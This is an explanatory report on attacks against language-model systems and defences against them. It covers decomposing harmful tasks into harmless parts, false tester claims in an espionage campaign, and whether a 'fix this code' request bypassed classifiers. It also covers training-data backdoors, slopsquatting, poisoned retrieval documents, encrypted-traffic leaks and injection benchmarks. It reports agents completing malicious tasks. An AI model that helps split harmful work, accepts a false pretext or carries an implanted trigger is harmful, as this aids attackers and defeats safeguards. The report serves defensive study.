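News reports differ on whether Moussouris thought there had been a jailbreak. Kahn writes that Moussouris described the jailbreak as simple, while Techzine reports that Moussouris "asserts that no jailbreak occurred". Moussouris never uses the word "jailbreak" in the original post, but describes the Amazon paper as about "guardrail bypass techniques" and then writes of defenders who ask a model to fix bugs and test the fixes, "That is not a guardrail bypass." Techzine's report is therefore closer to the post's meaning, though not to its wording. Moussouris also told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that this was "the model working as intended".

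### What the filter was supposed to stop

Whether "fix this code" was a jailbreak depends on whether the filter's target is a wording, an output or a capability.

If the filter's job is to refuse requests worded as security reviews, the Amazon researchers got past it by using a different verb. This is the least useful way to view the incident, because almost any dual-use request can be reworded to sound innocent. It also doesn't fit the usual idea of a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines jailbreaks as extra content added around a forbidden prompt. CNAS calls the incident a jailbreak even though the researchers added nothing around their prompt.

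If a user wants a particular output, whether they must bypass the filters depends on what that output is. Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is permitted, so most of what the researchers obtained was allowed, but writing exploits should be blocked. Anthropic's statement that the technique involved only routine defensive work is therefore hard to reconcile with its list in the one case where Fable 5 produced an exploit.

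If the filter is meant to block a capability, apparently nothing it should have blocked got through. Anthropic says it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and the other models found these flaws. Such a filter has to change as competitors improve, because an answer it should block in June may be freely available elsewhere by December.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz argues that there was no jailbreak but presents a good case for the other side. If a bear leaves its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry that it got out. The flaws in Amazon's test were easy, so other models' success on them doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code. To find out, Mowshowitz suggests taking real, unrepaired code with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models couldn't, then seeing whether "fix this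 code" gave a Fable 5 user any advantage.

The earlier test, whether the model would do the same thing if the user asked openly, also depends on what the user wants. Fable 5 accepts an open request for repaired code but refused one for a list of security flaws, so a user who asks for repairs only to extract that list is getting around a refusal. A user who wants only the repairs sends the same three words. Moussouris argues that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier gives some support to that argument, since it stopped the technique but interrupted more ordinary coding.

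### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Suppose a school's homework assistant refuses to write essays. A pupil who wants one on the French Revolution asks in turn for a plan, three causes with dates, an example of a good opening, and ways to link the paragraphs. The pupil joins the answers together and hands in an essay that is largely the assistant's work. Honest pupils ask for the same things, so refusing any of them would make the assistant less useful.

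Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, describe this with sets. A task h requires a set of pieces I_h, and a complete answer to request Bₜ supplies the pieces Cap(Bₜ). The user succeeds once the n answered requests together cover the task:

I_h ⊆ Cap(B₁) ∪ Cap(B₂) ∪ … ∪ Cap(Bₙ)

For the essay, I_h contains the plan, the causes, the opening and the links. A filter that judges one request at a time checks each Cap(Bₜ) separately, and none of them is an essay. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the filter already judges each request correctly.

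*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), one of the earlier experiments, paired each of two weak models with stronger, better-protected models. To produce a malicious script, the weak model generated related but harmless programming tasks. The stronger model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it wrote the script. Both weak models succeeded more often this way than they did alone, and more often than any of the stronger models did alone.

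The benefit of splitting depends on the subject. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found only a modest gain over asking directly for hacking, and a larger gain for biology. The gain can be small because the model already answers many of the direct questions.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) extended the experiment to agents that use real software, such as databases and file stores. They wrote 253 harmful tasks, including data theft and tampering with financial records, and had GPT-4o split each into an average of six parts. Leading agents refused most of the complete tasks but far fewer of the parts. Three classifiers that saw each part on its own rated about 97% of the parts harmless.

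That 97% probably overstates how harmless the parts were. An agent would readily refuse to insert a backdated row into an audit log, so the splitting program kept the operation and the incriminating values in separate instructions. It could also put a harmful instruction in a file in one step and have a later step carry it out. The later step looks harmless to a classifier that can't see the file. Splitting a task this way is closer to the disguised requests that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers than to the pupil's questions, and a check on what the agent did to the database might have caught it.

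Splitting a task also requires the user to know which parts it needs and how to join them, unless another model can do that work. Kothamasu and colleagues left out tasks that a weak model without safeguards could complete alone, since nobody would need to split those.

### Asking openly

An agent may also carry out a malicious request that the user hasn't disguised. AgentHarm, an early benchmark of this by Andriushchenko and colleagues, has 110 basic tasks in areas such as fraud and cybercrime, each requiring an agent to use two to eight simulated tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak. Adding a general-purpose jailbreak raised compliance to 73% and cut refusals from 49% to 14%.

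GPT-4o dates from 2024. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, gave four recent models the same 194 openly malicious requests.

| Model | Refused completely | Gave no actionable help |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.2% | 66.0% |

The second column is higher because some agents didn't refuse but still produced little of use. The models still gave actionable help with about 23% to 35% of the requests. These figures aren't directly comparable with AgentHarm's because the tasks and scoring differ. None of the models refused more than one of 57 harmless tasks, which suggests their developers could make them somewhat stricter without obstructing many honest users.

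The best-protected commercial models refuse more often, and Kothamasu and colleagues found high refusal rates among leading commercial agents given complete tasks. But refusal in one setting may not carry over to another. The coding agents described earlier refused nothing when they controlled physical devices.

A developer who reports only how well a model resists jailbreaks may miss an easier form of misuse. An attacker with 100 targets could ask for help with each, without a jailbreak, and use whatever the model provides.

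### Spies who said they were testers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an espionage group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack other organisations' computers. The operators divided the attack into phases and smaller tasks and ran them over many separate interactions. They also told the model that they were security testers. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the campaign as evidence that task splitting is being used outside the laboratory.

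The case is borderline because these two methods belong in different categories. Splitting the work into tasks that Claude would do for anyone needs no jailbreak. The lie, like the invented staff exercise described earlier, was a jailbreak if Claude would have refused without it.

A single campaign could include some steps that had to bypass safety filters and others that did not. The model might have scanned networks for any user but refused to use stolen passwords until the user gave a reason. Putting one label on the whole campaign would hide which steps depended on that reason being a lie.

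Anthropic's list for Fable 5 puts penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses, under "high-risk dual use". According to the list, legitimate and criminal versions of this work differ in who does it and with what authorisation, neither of which a prompt can prove. Fable 5's classifiers are therefore supposed to block it for everyone until Anthropic can identify legitimate testers, so falsely claiming to be one should not help. This rule is less effective against the small tasks, many of which are also part of ordinary network administration.

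### Using a different model

If one model refuses a request, the user can try another, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Some open-weight models have weak safeguards, and retraining, as described earlier, can remove whatever safeguards a model has.

An attacker who wanted only what the Amazon researchers had obtained could have used another model from the start. The availability of other models was part of the argument against the June order. Moussouris wrote that US export controls could not reach foreign and open-weight models, and expected many of them to match Fable and Mythos within months. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the same exploit. According to Kahn, about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar point.

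However, the argument works only for tasks that the other model can do. Anthropic restricts Mythos because it can find and combine flaws that weaker models miss, and an open-weight model that matches it on Amazon's easy examples may still miss those flaws. A safety filter on the strongest model is most useful for tasks that weaker models can't do. As open-weight models improve, the filter protects less, even if nobody bypasses it.

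An attacker can also use both kinds of model for one task, as in the 2024 experiment. The open-weight model makes the plan, writes the parts that a protected model would refuse, and joins everything together. The protected model solves only the difficult parts that look harmless, so its developer sees a series of reasonable questions but not the plan.

### What account monitoring can catch

The usual defence is to monitor the whole account instead of one request at a time. The homework assistant could record what each pupil has received and refuse the piece that would complete an essay. *Magnet* (2026) applies this idea to AI misuse by adding up the capabilities a user acquires across sessions. Anthropic also analyses patterns of use after the fact, and requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days partly for this purpose.

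Such monitoring does catch people. Virtual Uncle's *The Gap Between Elite Hackers and Amateurs Just Collapsed* summarises an Anthropic report on 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware. The number of attackers who escaped notice can't be inferred from the number of bans. The report also found that the least skilled users tried about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is a poor way to decide which accounts to investigate first.

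Monitoring depends on knowing which requests belong together. If the pupil asks for the plan and the causes from one account and the rest from another, neither account has received an essay. Two honest pupils could produce identical records. Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish these cases from the requests and account details alone, however much computing power it has, because the cases differ in who combines the answers afterwards.

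A monitor can still do well if honest users return through familiar accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can screen new accounts more strictly. It loses this advantage if honest users often use new accounts too. Suppose it then can't distinguish the two groups and is allowed to block only 1% of honest requests. If blocks are independent, an attacker who needs six answers gets all of them on the first attempt with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%.

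Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces of those tasks and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. When the kind of task was new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. An attacker that adjusted its approach after each block succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that kept to a fixed approach.

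These results assume that an attacker can keep opening accounts that the company can't link to each other. This is realistic for a free service with anonymous sign-up, but much less so for one that checks identity documents. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend linking accounts more reliably or making new ones expensive, rather than improving classifiers.

Verified access goes further by deciding in advance who may use the riskiest abilities. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. CNAS lists access based on verified identity as a possible response to a serious jailbreak. For penetration testing, such a check supplies the information that the prompt lacks, and it would have required the spies to prove their claim to be testers.

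Verification also excludes honest people who lack the right employer or documents, and Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks require users to give up some privacy. A criminal may steal a verified account, and an approved tester may turn to crime, so the company still has to monitor approved users. Neither monitoring nor verification applies to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

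## Which attacks need no deceptive instruction to the model at all?

Attackers could still exploit an LLM application whose model followed instructions only from authorized people and refused every harmful request. They might use a flaw in the software that runs the model's output, or tamper with the documents the model retrieves or the text it was trained on. An eavesdropper may be able to infer the topic of a user's question without sending the model anything.

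### Output that another program runs

Suppose an online shop lets customers ask about their orders in plain English. The model turns each question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and the application runs whatever the model writes. A customer types "Show me all the orders from March", and the model writes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE month = 'March'`

The query returns every customer's orders for March because nothing in it limits the results to the person asking. The model followed the request as worded, and nobody tricked it. The fault is in the application, which ran the query using a database account that could read everyone's orders.

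The developer could instead write a parameterised query, with question marks as the placeholders:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND month = ?`

The application takes the customer's number from the login and only the month from the model. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends parameterised queries for every database operation involving model output. Parameterised queries are less helpful if customers' questions vary so much that the model has to write the whole query. The developer then has to restrict what the database account can read and change.

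*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) found that applications built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, were highly vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) explain in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the chatbot's database account could read every table and run any SQL command, so an outsider could simply ask for the contents of the users table. Rules in the prompt against dangerous commands gave only partial protection, because an attacker could override them with an injection.

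A similar problem arises when a web page inserts the model's answer without encoding it. Encoding makes the browser display code as text instead of running it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case on the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. A user asked the model to decode a string of characters and return only the result, which was web-page code containing a script. The browser ran the script, which could read the token that kept the user logged in.

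An attacker gains little by running a script in their own browser, but the danger is greater if the application saves the answer, for example in a support ticket, and someone else opens it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) places such flaws under CWE-116, an established category for output that a program has not properly encoded.

The same mistake can let an attacker run commands on a server if the application passes the model's output to a command line. Researchers cited by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian looked for paths from a user's input, through the model, to functions that run code, and found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for building LLM applications.

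Most of the attacks that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe begin with an injected instruction. But the researchers conclude that the model usually doesn't create the underlying flaw, and that the application would be just as unsafe if an honest request or a model error produced the same output. They also tested seven models in one deliberately vulnerable web application, where an attacker tried to make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The models differed greatly in how readily they complied. A developer who switched to a more resistant model might therefore see fewer successful attacks, but the flaw would remain.

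### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install ready-made packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name, upload malware under it and wait for someone to follow the model's suggestion. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

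The programmer's request is honest, and the attacker never has to supply any text to the programmer's model. Spracklen and colleagues presented a study at USENIX Security 2025 in which 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. Commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 distinct package names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, one of them with open weights. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The open model was no longer much worse than the others, but the best of the five had a rate of 3.63%, no better than the 3.59% of the best model in the earlier study.

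All five models invented the same 104 names. These made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a small number of names. The registries' rules block some of these registrations. PyPI told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the names on an earlier, longer list.

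Attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered over about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during that time, but only one name on it was among the 25, and that package was empty. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. None of these counts measures how many programmers installed a harmful package.

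Checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe, because the check passes as soon as an attacker registers the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names its detector flagged as suspect already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The model makes the original mistake by suggesting the name, but the breach happens because a person or a coding agent installs the package without checking what it is. A company could prevent this by allowing people and agents to install only packages it has approved.

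### False documents in a retrieval store

A false document can mislead an assistant without containing any instructions. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from stored documents and emails, and a fraudster emails a notice that a supplier has changed its bank account. When an employee asks which account to pay, the assistant retrieves the notice and gives the fraudster's account number.

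An injection detector would find no command in the notice. Training the model to ignore instructions in emails wouldn't help either, because the assistant still has to use the information in them, as the recruitment software did with CVs. The safety filter would have nothing to block, since staff routinely ask for suppliers' account numbers.

This attack may differ from an injection only by a small change of wording. In the LangChain study, an attacker added a record to a job site's database with a command for the chatbot to ignore its instructions and report that there were no vacancies. A record stating that the company had filled every vacancy might have misled job seekers just as well, without giving the model a command.

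The false document must rank high enough for the application to retrieve it. Suppose the application retrieves the five passages most similar to the employee's question, and the genuine account details have a cosine similarity of 0.80. If the fraudster sends five notices that closely match the likely wording of the question, and each scores 0.85, the application retrieves only the false notices. If the fraudster sends only one, the model may receive both the genuine and the false details. Its answer might mention the conflict, or it might give the details from the more recent notice, which is the false one.

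EchoLeak showed that an outsider can plant an email that the application retrieves for questions on many subjects, although that email also contained instructions. False documents are dangerous if the application treats a stranger's email as equal to a record that staff have checked, which is a weakness in how the company manages its document store. For something as important as a bank account, the developer could restrict the application to the company's own supplier records.

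### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant text in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much planted text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

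Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a few hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. Here, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 was enough to reduce quality noticeably, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

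Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained only about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. An attacker could plausibly publish 250 web pages and hope that a developer collects them.

However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, including its safety training. In another experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the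 effect. Their largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones.

The researchers implanted a more dangerous behaviour at a later stage, by retraining an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It learned to refuse harmful requests but comply if a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The trigger works like a jailbreak the attacker has installed in advance. But the attacker needs access to the data for this later training, which often comes from hired contractors rather than the open web. It is less clear how feasible it would be to gain that access.

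These attacks exploit weaknesses in how the model's developer collects and checks training data. A company that builds an application on the finished model can't remove a backdoor by rewriting its prompts.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the length of each piece, because the encrypted version is only longer by a constant C:

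size(encrypted text) = size(original text) + C

Anyone who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record these lengths and the time between the pieces without sending anything to the model.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the traffic pattern reveals what a conversation is about. They sent 28 models many versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. Classifiers then learned to tell the two groups apart from the traffic alone. Asking about the law is harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse, but a government might want to use the same method to find out who is asking about protests or banned books.

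Such an eavesdropper would be looking for rare conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The figure for false alarms is fragile. For several models, when the eavesdropper tried to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth, the projected share of correct alarms fell from 100% to 10.5%. A single mistake among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would be enough to cause this. It scales up to about 4.3 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, compared with an average of half a correct alarm:

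0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10%

The experiment is therefore good evidence that traffic reveals something about a conversation's subject, but weaker evidence that a government could monitor a whole country without many false accusations. Microsoft (2025) warned that the figures were projections from limited data, though it considered the threat practical.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each piece of an answer. Mistral and xAI also added protections, but some other companies declined to add any or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

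Microsoft says its fix reduced the attack until it was no longer a practical risk. In the paper's test of random padding, the classifier's score, which combines how many targets it caught with how many of its alarms were correct, fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Both can be true, because a small loss of accuracy produces many more false alarms when the target is rare. Padding also hides only the lengths, not the timing.

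Traffic can reveal more than the subject. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) were 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models was answering, and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request a user had made, when guessing would give about 17%. They were up to 90.7% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. But they used fairly small open models, and the eavesdropper had to have example traffic for every category it might need to identify. The results don't show how well the padding on commercial services works.

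The weakness is in how the service sends its answers. The service could send each answer all at once, but users would wait longer to see anything.

### Running up the bill

Companies usually pay for a model by the token, so an attacker can cost them money just by making an application process a lot of text. This can also slow the service for other users. OWASP calls the problem "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list.

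Agents can be especially expensive because the application runs the model again after each tool call, on a longer conversation. If each of n runs adds m tokens to the context, the total number of tokens the model has to read is:

m + 2m + … + nm = mn(n + 1)/2

With 1,000 new tokens per run, 10 runs require 55,000 tokens and 100 runs require about 5 million. Ten times as many runs use about 92 times as many tokens. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the bill but not the number of tokens.

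A user could increase an application's token use with an ordinary request, such as asking a shopping agent to compare every product in an enormous catalogue. Iyer and colleagues report that published attacks have multiplied token use by up to 46, though this figure is not typical. At that rate, 10,000 requests that normally cost one cent each would cost $4,600 instead of $100. Some attacks in this category, however, plant instructions, for example to trigger expensive tool calls.

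None of the six sets of tests that Iyer and colleagues examined covers attacks on cost or availability. A model could therefore do well on all of them even if the application around it had no spending limit. The developer can limit the length of answers, the number of tool calls and the amount each user can spend.

### Ordinary bugs in the surrounding software

Some attacks on LLM applications barely involve the model. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application call many companies' models in the same way. When a request arrives, LiteLLM checks the caller's key against a database. From version 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, it put the key into the text of the database query instead of passing it as a separate parameter.

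LiteLLM's key check had a conventional SQL injection flaw. Someone with no account could send a specially written key to read the database and possibly change it, and could then gain access to the credentials that LiteLLM manages. No model had to read the attacker's text, so neither safety training nor a prompt-injection detector could have helped.

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026), a public vulnerability record, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May 2026. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit it within about 36 hours of its being listed in a public advisory database. LiteLLM had released a corrected version by then. *Security Update*, by the company's executives Dholakia and Jaffer, says the damage depended partly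 on what each customer stored in the database and whether outsiders could reach the gateway.

Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code without logging in. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that exploitation began within 20 hours of disclosure.

### Which flaws are peculiar to language models?

One way to tell whether an attack needs a deceptive instruction is to imagine a conventional program or a person doing the model's job and ask how much of the flaw would remain.

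| Weakness | What would remain without a language model | What the language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output | A program could still run a user's text unchecked | An ordinary sentence can become code, so checking the user's input for code misses it |
| Invented packages | Programmers would still mistype names | Many users receive the same wrong names |
| False documents | An employee could still find and believe the false notice | The answer may leave out clues, such as the sender's address |
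| Poisoned training data | Nothing, unless the replacement also learned from data | Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the program's code |
| Traffic leaks | Observers can already identify websites from encrypted traffic | Sending an answer token by token reveals finer detail |
| Running up costs | Attackers could still flood the service with requests | One short request can start a long series of expensive runs |
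| The LiteLLM flaw | All of it | Nothing |

Only training-data poisoning depends entirely on the system having learned from data, and it is not unique to language models. Most of the other attacks are older problems that a language model makes easier to exploit or harder to notice.

The distinction affects how completely a developer can fix a flaw. LiteLLM's customers could remove the flaw by installing version 1.83.7, and the online shop can stop customers from reading each other's orders by restricting its database account. No update can yet guarantee that a model will never invent a package name, so a company that uses coding agents has to control what the agents install.

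## Which defences work against which attacks?

A model that refuses more harmful requests is not necessarily harder to hijack. Developers have made planted instructions much less likely to work, but attackers who can keep trying still succeed on some tasks. Permissions and other limits in ordinary code can stop a harmful action even after an attacker has hijacked the model. They offer little protection against false information in a document, or against a user who only wants harmful text.

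### Refusals and hijacking in the same models

Anthropic tests its models for both weaknesses and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how four models handled harmful requests. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra classifiers it adds for the public.

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful questions | Refusals of malicious coding requests | Refusals of malicious computer tasks |
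|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 85.7% |

Mythos 5.1 did worst on harmful questions. But Fable 5.1, the same model with extra classifiers, got Anthropic's best result so far on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of planted instructions.

Most of the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful questions came from questions about illegal drugs. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request, such as what dose to inject, and then give related practical details. Correcting that habit wouldn't help the model distinguish its user's requests from instructions in a stranger's email. A system prompt helped a lot on the harmful questions. With the one from Anthropic's chat product, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.5% of them.

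Whether Opus 5 refuses more than the other models also depends on the test. It refused the fewest malicious coding requests but the most malicious computer tasks.

The comparison with the injection result isn't entirely fair, because Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with its blocking classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. The safety filter may have contributed to the good injection result, since some of the planted instructions were attempts to compromise a computer system, and a classifier that detects hacking might catch those.

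Refusal of harmful requests and resistance to injection sometimes improve together. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on both, although it also refused more harmless coding requests. A developer can work on both problems at once, so a shared improvement doesn't show that one caused the other. A causal link also fits poorly with the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which agents resisted most planted instructions but almost never explicitly refused them.

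Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that the model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections. Both could be right, because the system card covers more than one injection test.

### What an injection score measures

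A prompt-injection score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected rates would be:

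1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rate after 100 attempts is far lower than 99%, probably because some tasks withstand nearly every attack while others are easily compromised. A developer would therefore learn more from a list of the tasks on which attacks succeeded than from the average.

The kind of task can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

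Newer models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the Fable 5 card, an attacker that adapted its text and had 200 attempts per coding scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

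Willison cited results from May 2025 in which Claude Opus 4, while using a computer, resisted 71% of attacks without safeguards and 89% with them. Without safeguards, it did slightly worse than the older Sonnet 3.7, which resisted 74%. Willison considered it still very bad for one attack in ten to succeed, and wrote that even stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security.

Fable 5.1 got its good result against a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan chose 1,804 texts from its public competitions that had worked against several models, and used them in 37 scenarios. A fixed set lets a developer compare models on the same attacks, but a real attacker could write new ones for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also notes that models attacked in those competitions typically score worse, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. A newer model may therefore look safer partly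 because none of the attacks were written for it.

An attack with a 2% success rate can succeed against more than 2% of users. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and if it works on one assistant, it will probably work on most assistants that run the same model with the same tools.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they publish different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser scenarios for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used an internal test of connections to outside services for GPT-5.5.

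### Training a model to rank instructions by source

The simplest way to teach a model to ignore planted instructions is to train it to act as it would have without them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the week's emails about a contract. The developer records the assistant's actions on a clean mailbox, then adds an instruction to one of the emails and trains the assistant to be more likely to take the recorded actions despite that instruction.

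The developer can also let the assistant act for itself and reward good results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the usual reward as

R = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent earns 1 only if it does the user's task and nothing for the attacker.

Such training can also help against jailbreaks. *The Instruction Hierarchy* found that training GPT-3.5 to rank instructions made it better at resisting jailbreaks, although the training examples contained none. This makes sense for jailbreaks that imitate a system message or another trusted source. It is less expected for the grandmother story, because that story does come from the user.

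Training a model on attacks may make it less useful. An agent can refuse a harmful request from its user and stop there, but an agent that finds a planted instruction must still finish the user's task, often using information from the same email. He and colleagues trained two small models on attacks from two automated tools, then gave them 97 ordinary tasks with no attack.

| Model | Tasks completed before training | After copying recorded actions | After training with rewards |
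|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 48–52 | 53–59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 15–16 | 25–29 |

Rewards preserved more of the models' usefulness, but not all of it. He and colleagues think this is partly because the reward is too crude. An agent that ignores the planted text but stops halfway through the user's task gets 0, the same as a hijacked agent, so the score doesn't show what went wrong.

The losses also make the security gains harder to judge, because a model that completes fewer tasks for its user will probably also complete fewer for an attacker. In hijacking tests, at most 15–20% of attacks succeeded against the Llama models that copied recorded actions, but those models could do fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before.

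Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who object that attackers can claim priority for their own text. This objection fairly describes current models, given what Ye and colleagues found about role confusion.

### Why more training attacks gave a weaker defence

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on more injection attacks were easier to hijack. The finding comes from He and colleagues, who attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks with two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

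He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using rewards. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. In two of the attacks, the attacker could revise its text over about 250 attempts per task. They scored each copy on whichever attack worked best against it. An attacker could hijack the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

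Zorz explains that the researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both collections therefore seem to have helped, but the larger one helped less.

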